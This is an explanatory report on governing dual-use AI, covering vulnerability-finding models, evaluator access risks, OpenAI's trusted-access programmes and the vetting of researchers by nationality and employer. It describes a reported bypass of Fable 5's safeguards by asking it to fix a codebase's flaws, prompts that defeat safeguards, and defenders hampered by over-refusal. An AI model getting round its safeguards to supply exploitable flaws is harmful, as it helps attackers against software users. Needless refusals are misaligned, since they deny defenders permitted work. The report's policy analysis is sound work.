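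A dual-use *activity* looks the same whatever its purpose. A scientist who makes a flu virus spread more easily between mammals may want to know which wild strains to watch for, or may want to start an epidemic. An inspector who watches this work learns less about its purpose, so safety depends more on who does it and where the virus goes afterwards.

A dual-use *output* is a single result that both defenders and attackers can use as it stands, such as a report of a software flaw. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. If somebody sends 200 bytes, the other 136 overwrite the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the program run his own commands. A useful report names the line of code and the missing check, which is information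 that a programmer needs to fix the flaw and an attacker needs to exploit it.

An attacker and a programmer who read the same report of a software flaw still have different work to do. The attacker has to find a computer that runs the program and get past its other defences. The programmer has to write and test a fix, then wait for everybody to install it. Publishing the fix also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then attack people who haven't updated.

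Most of the items and activities in pathogen research are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. An attacker who has a culture still has to grow enough of it, keep it stable in storage and spread it in a form that infects people. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a liquid containing anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because the cult had used a vaccine strain and partly because its spray worked badly.

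Some biological research is useful to both defenders and attackers. In 2011 two research teams identified mutations that let H5N1 bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. Health officials could use the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain, and an attacker could use it to build one. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, but later supported publishing revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012. Anyone who wanted to misuse the papers still had to make the virus, whereas an AI model that finds a software flaw can often also write the code to exploit it.

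### A request to fix some code

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arose from a request for a dual-use output. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had described, only verbally, a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass, and that defenders use this ability every day.

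The government's side is harder to reconstruct because its letter gave no details of its concern. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials had grown worried after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials had reason for alarm if they believed that a harmless-sounding request could give Fable 5 users access to that model's hacking skill.

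Both sides could be right about the facts. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker can ask for repairs and keep only the list of flaws. The minor flaws in the demonstration don't show what the model would have found in more important code. But blocking the request does little good if attackers can make it to another model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, don't also pose. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. Stamos now works for an AI security company, so he has relevant expertise but also a professional interest in defenders keeping their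 tools.

The wording of such a request reveals very little about the sender. A programmer might send it about her own product, a consultant about a client's, and a criminal about stolen code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged the same difficulty four months before the order, using the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example. The word "my" doesn't prove that the code belongs to the sender, and anyone can obtain the code of open-source software.

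A developer could try letting a model find and fix flaws but not write working attacks. This would help, since far more people need repairs than attack code. But defenders sometimes need attack code to show a sceptical manager that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair has worked. In an example from OpenAI, a defender testing a fix for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites, asks for a demonstration attack. The default version of GPT-5.5 flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk.

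### What evaluators need

People who test AI models have a similar problem, because access that helps an evaluator find a dangerous ability can also help a thief or a saboteur. Hurel and colleagues made a matrix that rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of eight risks. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only slightly or indirectly.

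| Access | Risks rated high | Number rated medium | Number rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Bypassing safeguards | 4 | 2 |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | 4 | 0 |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use in real attacks; access that outlasts its permission | 3 | 0 |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None | 4 | 1 |
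| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | 3 | 2 |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts its permission | 1 | 0 |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that outlasts its permission | 4 | 2 |

Changing the model's internals gets the most high ratings, and Hurel and colleagues identify it as the riskiest kind of access. It includes fine-tuning, which was the most reliable way to bring out hidden abilities in the elicitation experiments. This kind of access therefore seems to be both the most useful and the most dangerous.

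The pattern does not hold for all eight. Evaluators also depend heavily on tools, such as the debugger that helped Project Zero sharply raise its models' scores. Yet access to tools and outside connections gets only one high and one medium rating. Access to the computing infrastructure gets two high ratings, although knowing how the servers are arranged reveals little about whether a model can design a virus. A developer could therefore give evaluators broad access to tools and restrict access to its servers without making most evaluations much worse.

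Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on workshops, published research and known incidents, and call them indicative. Google, which funded the work, has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The ratings describe how much each kind of access would contribute to an attack, not how likely an evaluator is to attempt one. An honest evaluator with high-risk access may be less dangerous than a careless one with low-risk access.

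Some of the danger of fine-tuning also depends on which copy of the model the evaluator changes. If she alters the copy that serves customers, she changes the model for all of them. If she works on a separate copy that the developer later deletes, her changes disappear with it. Hurel and colleagues accordingly recommend fine-tuning in an isolated environment, along with:

- secure computing environments that do not let evaluators export the weights;
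- screening of evaluators' staff, logs of their sessions and hardware keys for logging in;
- permissions that expire automatically;
- contracts that require evaluators to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and that protect research done in good faith from legal claims.

These controls are good at preventing theft and closing forgotten accounts, but they can do less about what the evaluator learns. If she discovers a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, she will still know it after her login expires. The developer needs the prompt to repair the safeguards, and an attacker could use it unchanged, so it is a dual-use output too. The developer then has to rely on having chosen a trustworthy evaluator and on the contract she signed.

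### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has tried to separate defenders from attackers mainly by checking who they are. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. According to a copy of OpenAI's announcement, individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. The rules still barred members from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation.

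In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI argued that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective checks that it could increasingly automate. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) said that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity.

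The company still had to choose who got access at first, and it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might restrict the permissive models for customers who did not let it keep their data and for people who used the models through other companies' platforms, because it could see less of what these users were doing.

OpenAI also tried to make approved accounts harder to steal. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July the company told individual members to start logging in with a hardware-backed passkey. According to its help page, OpenAI now requires a physical security key, and the deadline for existing members is 1 October. A remote thief can't easily copy such a key, but a willing accomplice can still hand it over.

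On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Under the current rules on OpenAI's help page, Blue members get fewer refusals from some general models, but Astra, the model behind the August training pause, keeps its standard safeguards for them. Organisations in the Red tier get fewer refusals from Astra and can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and organisations must connect to it from approved internet addresses. These rules grade access by risk, with stricter vetting for more dangerous models.

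### The August revocations

Nine days after the two tiers appeared, members began to find they had lost access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, several people describe using Daybreak Blue normally until about 19 August, then seeing a page inviting them to restart verification. Five researchers told the news site TechCrunch they had lost access, according to SentiSense's summary of the coverage, *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*.

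OpenAI blamed a technical issue in its verification process. It said it had corrected the issue and removed access from the affected accounts, called this "our error" and asked people to verify again. Nothing public connects the removals to the training pause, although news of the pause came in the same week and made them look like part of a wider tightening. OpenAI's wording also does not make clear whether the faulty process approved people it should have rejected or the correction removed people who were properly approved.

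Verifying again did not always work. One member wrote that he had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and then received a message that he might be ineligible. Support staff told him they couldn't restore the earlier result or change the new one. Others said the system locked them out after three attempts. These complaints come from people with a reason to be annoyed, and they don't show how common the problem was. But OpenAI's help page confirms that reapplying does not guarantee access and that support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

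The older regimes are slower, but they give applicants more ways to challenge a mistake. A microbiologist who fails the select agent programme's security risk assessment can appeal in writing, and an analyst who loses a security clearance normally receives reasons and a chance to answer them. OpenAI could add an appeal and still use automated checks for most applicants. It would have to pay people to hear the appeals, and explain refusals well enough for honest applicants to contest them without teaching attackers how to pass.

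Refusals can also discourage work that nobody meant to forbid. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another forum thread, a paying customer who had failed verification wrote that ChatGPT regularly flagged requests about their own code, and that they had become nervous about asking anything related to security in case OpenAI closed their account. Several people in the thread had moved to Anthropic's equivalent programme, so competition between developers limits the harm to defenders, but it also gives a determined attacker more than one programme to try.

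### What an identity check can achieve

A little probability shows why OpenAI checks identities at all, and what it costs. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask a model to find flaws is an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (share of attackers who show the evidence ÷ share of defenders who show it)

If attackers and defenders send the same request, the two shares are equal and the odds stay at 1 to 999. A filter that reads only the request can refuse everyone or help everyone, but it can't tell attackers from defenders. Making the filter more intelligent doesn't help if the requests are identical.

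Now suppose that 90% of defenders pass an identity check and only 10% of attackers do. The odds that somebody who passed is an attacker fall to 1/999 × 0.1/0.9, or about 1 to 9,000. That is a large improvement, but among a million applicants, the check would turn away 99,900 defenders and 900 attackers, or 111 defenders for every attacker.

Whether this screening is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker would do with the permissive model and how much the rejected defenders lose. OpenAI reduces the defenders' loss by letting them keep the standard model, which still helps with a lot of defensive work. The benefit of screening is smaller if rejected attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model. Attackers may also pass more often than one time in ten, because a spy with a real job at a security company has a genuine identity and a plausible reason for every request.

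### Reviewing one project at a time

Biologists regularly approve dual-use research by reviewing one project at a time, even though they can't be certain what the researchers intend. It is reasonable to ask why AI developers can't do the same.

The select agent programme requires separate approval for "restricted experiments". These include making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug in ways that could make the disease harder to control, and building DNA that contains the genes for certain very lethal toxins. Reviewers can examine the organism, the method and the laboratory before work begins, and can refuse approval or set conditions. The new federal rules on gain-of-function research also rely on reviewing borderline plans in advance. Advance review can work because a project lasts for months in a building that inspectors can visit, and its plan describes most of what the scientists will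 do.

Individual prompts are far too numerous to review this way. If each of the select agent programme's 230 registered institutions proposed a restricted experiment every week, far more than anyone would expect in such a narrow category, reviewers would have about 12,000 plans to read in a year. The accounts linked to Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests on their busiest day. At one minute per request, reading them all would take about 6,250 people a full eight-hour day.

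A single prompt also reveals too little to judge, because an attacker can split a plan into many requests that each look harmless. Automated monitoring handles the volume of requests, but it has to examine the whole conversation, and sometimes several accounts together, to reconstruct anything like the plan that a biology reviewer receives at the start.

The better way to borrow from biology is to review whole projects, so that one approval covers many prompts. Security companies already do something similar. Before a penetration test, in which a client pays specialists to try to break into its systems, the client signs a document listing the systems they may attack and the dates. OpenAI requires Daybreak members to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A developer could ask for the signed document and use technical controls to limit the model to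 the listed code and computers. The developer could then check what the owner has allowed instead of guessing what the tester intends. Hurel and colleagues propose something close to this for evaluators, with connections to the model that permit only a defined task.

Project review works less well for open-source software, which often has no single owner to give permission. Anyone may study the Linux kernel, for instance, and outside researchers find many of its flaws. An attacker's project and a researcher's could have the same plan, target and result, and differ only in what each person did with the flaws afterwards.

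### Following the flaw

Researchers and attackers act differently only after they have the answer, so a developer could focus on what users do with it. Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, software researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maintainers privately and give them time to fix it, commonly up to 90 days, before publishing the details. A developer that hosts its own model has a record of the flaws the model found, so it could require approved users to report them by a deadline, or it could report them itself.

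Reporting software flaws promptly to maintainers would reduce the danger even if the developer never worked out who the attackers were, because it would shorten the time attackers have to exploit each flaw. But customers with private code would object if the developer passed details of flaws in it to anyone else. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects could receive more reports than they can handle, many of them wrong. And an attacker who is ready to act the same day could still exploit a flaw before it was fixed.

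Developers can also learn about a user's intent from the rest of the session. If someone finds a flaw and then asks how to erase the traces of a break-in, the second request is much stronger evidence of bad intent than the first, because few defenders would ask that about a stranger's computer. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to be more cautious about what users intend. A careful attacker can avoid giving this evidence by using the model only to find flaws and doing the rest with another model.

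Security teams have a particular reason to keep their prompts out of a developer's records, since the prompts may describe weaknesses in their own defences. OpenAI tries to accommodate them by letting customers whose data it does not retain use GPT-6 Cyber, but only after they set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Reporting a flaw quickly is most useful when somebody can fix it quickly, but flaws in cryptography often can't be fixed quickly. If a mathematician finds a weakness in a widely used cipher, engineers may need years to replace the cipher in bank cards, phones and government networks. Replacing it also doesn't protect encrypted messages that a spy has already recorded.

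In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

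Much like the rules for secrets, the agency's proposal would limit access to a short list of readers with a strict need to know. But the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so keeping a weakness secret may help with the second job while endangering the first. This conflict does not make the request unreasonable, but it is a reason to involve someone outside the agency in deciding how long a finding stays secret.

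The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is most convincing for weaknesses that other models could soon find, because secrecy then delays the defenders without stopping the attackers for long. If a weakness is likely to stay hidden for years, withholding the details while engineers replace the cipher would do more good. The companies would have to estimate how soon other models could find the weakness, and recent open-weight models have trailed the best public ones by only a few months.

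## The number, nationality and affiliation of AI researchers

The fifth condition for a graded-access regime is that the people given access to a restricted finding or model are few enough to vet, belong to accountable institutions and fall under one jurisdiction. The large number of AI researchers is a fair objection to copying the select agent programme for pathogens, but a weak one to copying security clearances, since the US government has cleared millions of people. Clearances are still a poor fit for AI because many researchers are foreign, some have no employer to sponsor them, and new models often come out faster than the government can clear a new applicant.

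### How many researchers there are

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, and any estimate depends on who counts as one. Element AI, a Canadian company, found about 22,400 people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2018. The field has grown a lot since then. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, drew nearly 20,000 participants in 2024, and another, AAAI, received almost 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting. Most papers have several authors, but many authors submit more than one paper. A round figure of 100,000 active researchers worldwide is reasonable for a calculation, but the real number could be much higher or lower. It would be much higher if it included every engineer who builds products with AI.

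The Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024, so 100,000 is about 11 times as many. But far more than 100,000 people are eligible for security clearances. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the intelligence office that oversees clearances, counted 4,243,937 eligible people on 1 October 2019. About 2.95 million of them were "in access", meaning that an agency had briefed them and they could read classified material. The others had passed the vetting but did not need the material at the time.

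More recent figures are less complete. The job site ClearanceJobs reports that about 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal 2026, and that 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. These numbers cover the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. They leave out four intelligence agencies and include people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming federal vetting.

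| | People approved | Approvals in one year | Time to approve 100,000 people at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents, 2024 | 8,902 | 4,210 | About 24 years |
| US security clearances, fiscal 2019 | 4,243,937 | 964,138 | About 38 days |

Both columns of approvals include renewals. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that 63% of the 305 clearance statistics it examined for one quarter of fiscal 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. GAO did not check the 2019 count of cleared people, but the true number would be below 100,000 only if that count were more than 40 times too high.

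### What the 24 years leave out

The figure of 24 years comes from dividing 100,000 researchers by 4,210 approvals a year. It is too optimistic in one respect, because approvals last only three years and renewals would soon take up all the capacity. At 4,210 approvals a year, the programme can keep at most 12,630 people approved at once (3 × 4,210), so it would never reach 100,000. Keeping 100,000 people approved would take about 33,300 approvals a year, roughly eight times the present rate.

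The figure is too pessimistic in other respects. The 4,210 approvals reflect how many people needed access to select agents in 2024, not how many the FBI could have checked. An electronic search of records takes much less work than a clearance investigation, and according to ODNI, even clearance approvals rose by 44% in one year. An eightfold increase in records searches would cost money, but it wouldn't require a new kind of system.

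Most AI researchers do not need deep access to a guarded model. Many work on small models of their own, on open-weight models or on theory. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. Even at the select agent programme's present rate, checking all of them would take less than two months. The number to check would grow if it included security specialists and biologists who want models with fewer safeguards, but it would probably stay far below 100,000.

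Registering institutions may be harder to speed up than checking people. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects each new applicant's site before it issues a certificate. In 2024 it received only three applications and approved one of them, along with another that had been pending since 2019. An AI regime that copied this step would have to inspect companies and university departments that had never been through anything similar.

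The calculation also treats every researcher as equally easy to check. The FBI's search relies mainly on records that American agencies hold, so finding nothing against a researcher who has never lived in the United States is weak evidence of a clean background.

### Where they come from and where they work

MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the careers of authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022. Among those it placed in roughly the top fifth of the field, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Of those at American institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States.

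The country of a first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality. Some people who studied in China have since become American citizens or permanent residents, and some people with American degrees are foreign. The figures are also four years old, and the share of top researchers working in China had been rising quickly. In MacroPolo's earlier study, of the 2019 conference, only 11% of the top group worked there. Even so, a citizens-only rule would almost certainly exclude a large part of the research workforce inside the United States, and nearly all of it elsewhere.

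### Who is eligible

American laws differ in which foreigners they exclude. Security clearances are normally for citizens. The select agent rules admit most foreigners who are in the country lawfully, but bar nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are permanent residents. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models treated permanent residents like citizens and excluded every other foreigner.

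The table applies these rules to five people with clean records. The last column shows the order as Commerce first wrote it, though in practice Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone.

| Person | Select agent approval | Security clearance | Use of Fable 5 under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employed by a registered university | Possible | Possible, if the job requires it | Allowed |
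| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | Possible | Normally not | Allowed |
| Canadian on a US work visa | Possible | Normally not | Barred |
| Iranian on a US student visa | Barred | Normally not | Barred |
| American who works alone | Not without an institution | Not without a sponsor | Allowed |

The select agent rules allow a Chinese citizen to get approval to grow anthrax in an American laboratory, while the clearance rules normally bar the same person from reading a Confidential memo about that work. The difference makes sense because clearances mainly protect one government's secrets from other governments, so a reader's ties to another country matter a great deal. The select agent rules protect everyone from terrorists and criminals, who can come from any country, and the research these rules cover depends on scientists from many countries.

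A foreign government might want to steal an AI model's weights, and a criminal of any nationality might want the model's help with an attack. Nationality is more relevant to the first danger, so it makes more sense to consider it when deciding who may access the weights than when deciding who may send prompts.

### An employer that answers for the person

Neither the security clearance system nor the select agent program lets a person apply alone. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a recruitment page, says that vetting starts only after an agency has made the applicant a conditional job offer. A university that registers for select agents has to list everyone who will have access, describe their work and specify the rooms. The government can punish the university if one of its scientists breaks the rules, so the university has a reason to supervise them. There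 are 230 registered institutions for 8,902 people, so each institution is responsible for about 39 on average.

Independent AI researchers have nobody in this position. Some look for flaws in models or software in their spare time, some maintain open-source programs, and others live on small grants between jobs. A rule requiring an employer would exclude them all, including people who find serious problems because no company directs their work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is less restrictive because individuals can apply with proof of identity.

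The select agent rules contain a partial solution. A scientist who has passed the FBI's check can get access at other registered institutions as a guest or collaborator without a second check. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 9,225 access approvals for its 8,902 people, so a few hundred were for additional institutions. A university or non-profit could similarly host independent AI researchers for one project at a time. But it would probably choose people it already knew, and a talented stranger in Nairobi or Manila would have trouble finding a host.

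Having an employer isn't always reassuring either. The toxin researcher whom Anthropic caught using Claude was working for a state research programme, and the companies it accuses of distillation are large and well known. The researcher and the companies' staff all had employers who could have vouched for them. An institution's backing is useful only if the institution would object to the misuse, or if some government would punish the institution for taking part. Affiliation therefore has to be combined with jurisdiction, and a single country can combine them only for institutions within its reach.

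### How long vetting takes

The clearance system can process nearly a million cases in a year because it works on many at once, but each applicant waits for months. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows that from January to March 2026, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret clearances, and 148 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret clearances.

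Averages that include the slow cases are longer. For employees of defence contractors, ClearanceJobs reports 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. A Top Secret case takes 20 days to open, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Hiring more investigators would therefore shorten only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait. The intelligence agencies say clearance takes nine to twelve months on average for their own recruits.

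OpenAI introduced specialised security models in April, August and November 2026. A contractor's employee who applied for a Top Secret clearance in April would, on average, have received a decision around December, after two newer models had come out. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged closed models by 64 days, which is less than the wait for even the faster Secret clearances. If a company made new users wait for such a clearance, some could download a similar open-weight model before they received a decision.

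The delay is less serious for people who are already cleared. A clearance is tied to a person's job rather than to a particular document, and an AI company could likewise vet a researcher once and let her use each new model as it came out. The delay would then mainly affect newcomers and outside evaluators whom a developer calls in at short notice. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so anyone who wasn't vetted in advance would have missed the evaluation.

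The government has also shortened the wait. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of the workers it vets can start their jobs after a preliminary decision, based on partial checks, while the investigation continues. That estimate rests on incomplete reports from agencies, and permission to start a job doesn't necessarily include access to its secrets. The preliminary decisions take less than a month on average. When a vetted person moves to another organisation within the Department of War, the new organisation accepts the earlier vetting in about two days. AI companies could copy both practices by giving new users limited access at first and by recognising each other's checks. At present, a security researcher who loses access at OpenAI and turns to Anthropic has to start a new application.

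### Anthropic's foreign staff

The June order applied a citizenship rule to Anthropic, a company with an international staff. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by RUSI, quotes the directive as expressly including "foreign national Anthropic employees". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Taken literally, this could have barred some of the people who built the models from working on them, including any who knew how to fix the flaw that had worried the government. A plutonium plant avoids this problem by vetting its chemists before it hires them. Anthropic had hired its staff to work on a commercial product that no law had reserved for Americans until that afternoon.

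When Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 two weeks later, it exempted the foreign staff of Anthropic and of the organisations on its approved list. Their access now depended on their employer rather than their nationality. The government was evidently willing to let a company with a strong interest in protecting its model take responsibility for its own staff. The part of the rule that affected researchers most directly was thus among the first to be lifted, while other foreigners stayed barred until the controls ended.

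HSF Kramer points out that the controls also caused problems for multinational teams, whose American members might not be allowed to share a tool with colleagues abroad. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship, presumably so that it could obey a similar order. If it collects that data, the next order might not have to cut off everyone. But hundreds of millions of people might then have to disclose their nationality to use a general-purpose product, and those records would be valuable to thieves.

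### The case for nationality rules

Citizenship is a crude test, but governments have reasons for using it. A passport is much easier to check than a person's intentions, and a rule based on citizenship gives officials little room for favouritism. Investigators can interview an American applicant's former neighbours and obtain her court records, but a hostile government is unlikely to help them check one of its own citizens. Someone who leaks information can be arrested while still in the country, but may never face trial after going home to a country without an extradition treaty.

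A foreign government may have power over its citizens wherever they live. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Even without such a law, a government can put pressure on a researcher through her parents, and an honest person might give way. For the same reason, an American analyst's relatives abroad can count against her when she seeks access to secrets.

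AI has also had at least one serious case. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms.

Many of the worst leaks have come from citizens with clearances. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both Americans, sold secrets to Moscow for years. The atomic bomb project relied on foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, both gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. A strict rule against foreigners would have excluded Fermi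 along with Fuchs, and it would not have stopped Hall.

These cases suggest that nationality should be one fact among several in deciding who gets access. They don't establish whether foreigners pose a greater risk on average, because nobody knows how many leaks went undiscovered or how many the rules prevented. A rule that considers a person's particular ties, as the clearance process does for citizens, excludes fewer useful people than a ban on certain nationalities. It also takes longer and costs more, and officials can apply it unfairly.

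### What nationality rules do to research

Excluding a researcher from American models doesn't stop her from doing research, and it may lead her to do it for a competitor. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government withdrew his clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile development. His case shows how much the departure of one exceptional researcher can matter, though it can't show what most researchers would do.

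*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, provides more systematic evidence from a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. The Justice Department had recently ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several academics, some of whom were later cleared. Of the scientists surveyed, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Many of those who thought about leaving may stay, and the survey concerned investigations, not access rules. But access rules that single out the same people could plausibly add to their fear.

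AI safety research could suffer if only Americans may examine the strongest American models in depth. Foreign scientists would have to take the developers' safety claims on trust or wait for an open-weight model. Governments in Europe and Asia would then have fewer people of their own who could judge whether a model sold in their countries was dangerous. Allies would reduce this loss if each vetted its own citizens and accepted the others' results, as governments already do for some classified information. Researchers in other countries would still lack access.

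### RUSI's case against settling access as a security matter

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel, objects more to how governments are making the rules than to any one rule. She uses the term "securitisation" for cases where officials treat an issue as such a grave threat that exceptional measures seem justified and a small circle makes the decisions without the usual public debate. One of her main examples is the executive order of 2 June 2026, which asked developers to let the US government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order applies to models above a classified level of ability, so outsiders can't see why the government wants to examine one model and not another.

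Hurel accepts that these models matter to national security and that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving them different levels of access. She contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. In her view, people excluded by an access rule should be able to find out who set the rule and on what grounds, and have some way to challenge it.

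She expects several bad results if this doesn't happen. Each company will set its own tiers, so access will mean different things at different laboratories. Countries that can't rely on American models will build their own or turn to open-weight ones, and many of the most popular of those are Chinese. Singapore's national programme, for instance, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Without a common standard, each company also has to negotiate with the US government alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the company sells and to whom.

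The warning about open-weight models is the most relevant to safety. If an access rule drives a foreign company from a hosted model to one it can download, the developer can no longer monitor or stop what the company does. But many countries already wanted their own AI before June 2026, because of cost and national pride as well as security. The order probably strengthened that wish, but it is hard to say by how much, and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

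Hurel proposes that governments, companies and researchers agree on what the levels of access mean and publish the criteria for them. She admits that standards bodies work slowly, so she suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure and leaving formal standards until later. Published criteria would make decisions easier to challenge, but they wouldn't settle who should get in, since a government could publish a clear rule that excluded all foreigners. Publishing every criterion could also help a spy prepare an application that meets them all. The select agent programme still publishes its grounds for exclusion, perhaps because facts such as a criminal conviction are hard to hide from the FBI.

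### Checking identities by the thousand

AI companies have started to check large numbers of people by a quicker method while governments debate nationality. OpenAI began expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals two months after launching it.

An online identity check is fast because it checks much less. The applicant usually photographs a passport or driving licence and then her own face. Software checks the document for signs of forgery and compares the two faces. This can take a few minutes, and a person has to step in only when the software's result is unclear. The check shows that a real person with a particular name was probably in front of the camera, but it shows nothing about her past.

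Knowing a user's name is still useful. A developer can recognise a banned user who applies again, and the police can find a user who commits a crime. Identity checks also make it much more expensive to open accounts in bulk. If each of the roughly 25,000 accounts in the spring campaign linked to Alibaba had required a different face and passport, the operators would have needed that many people willing to lend their identities, or as many convincing fakes.

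A name and a clean record do not show what somebody intends to do. Of the 18 people whom the FBI's check excluded in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used drugs illegally, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. The Federal Select Agent Program does not report that any of them had planned to misuse a pathogen. The check screens for facts that Congress associated with danger, and a careful attacker will make sure that none of them apply to him.

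Some attackers pass a more thorough check by using another person's identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist hackers, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. The company caught him through monitoring after he was hired, because his work laptop began loading malicious software as soon as he received it.

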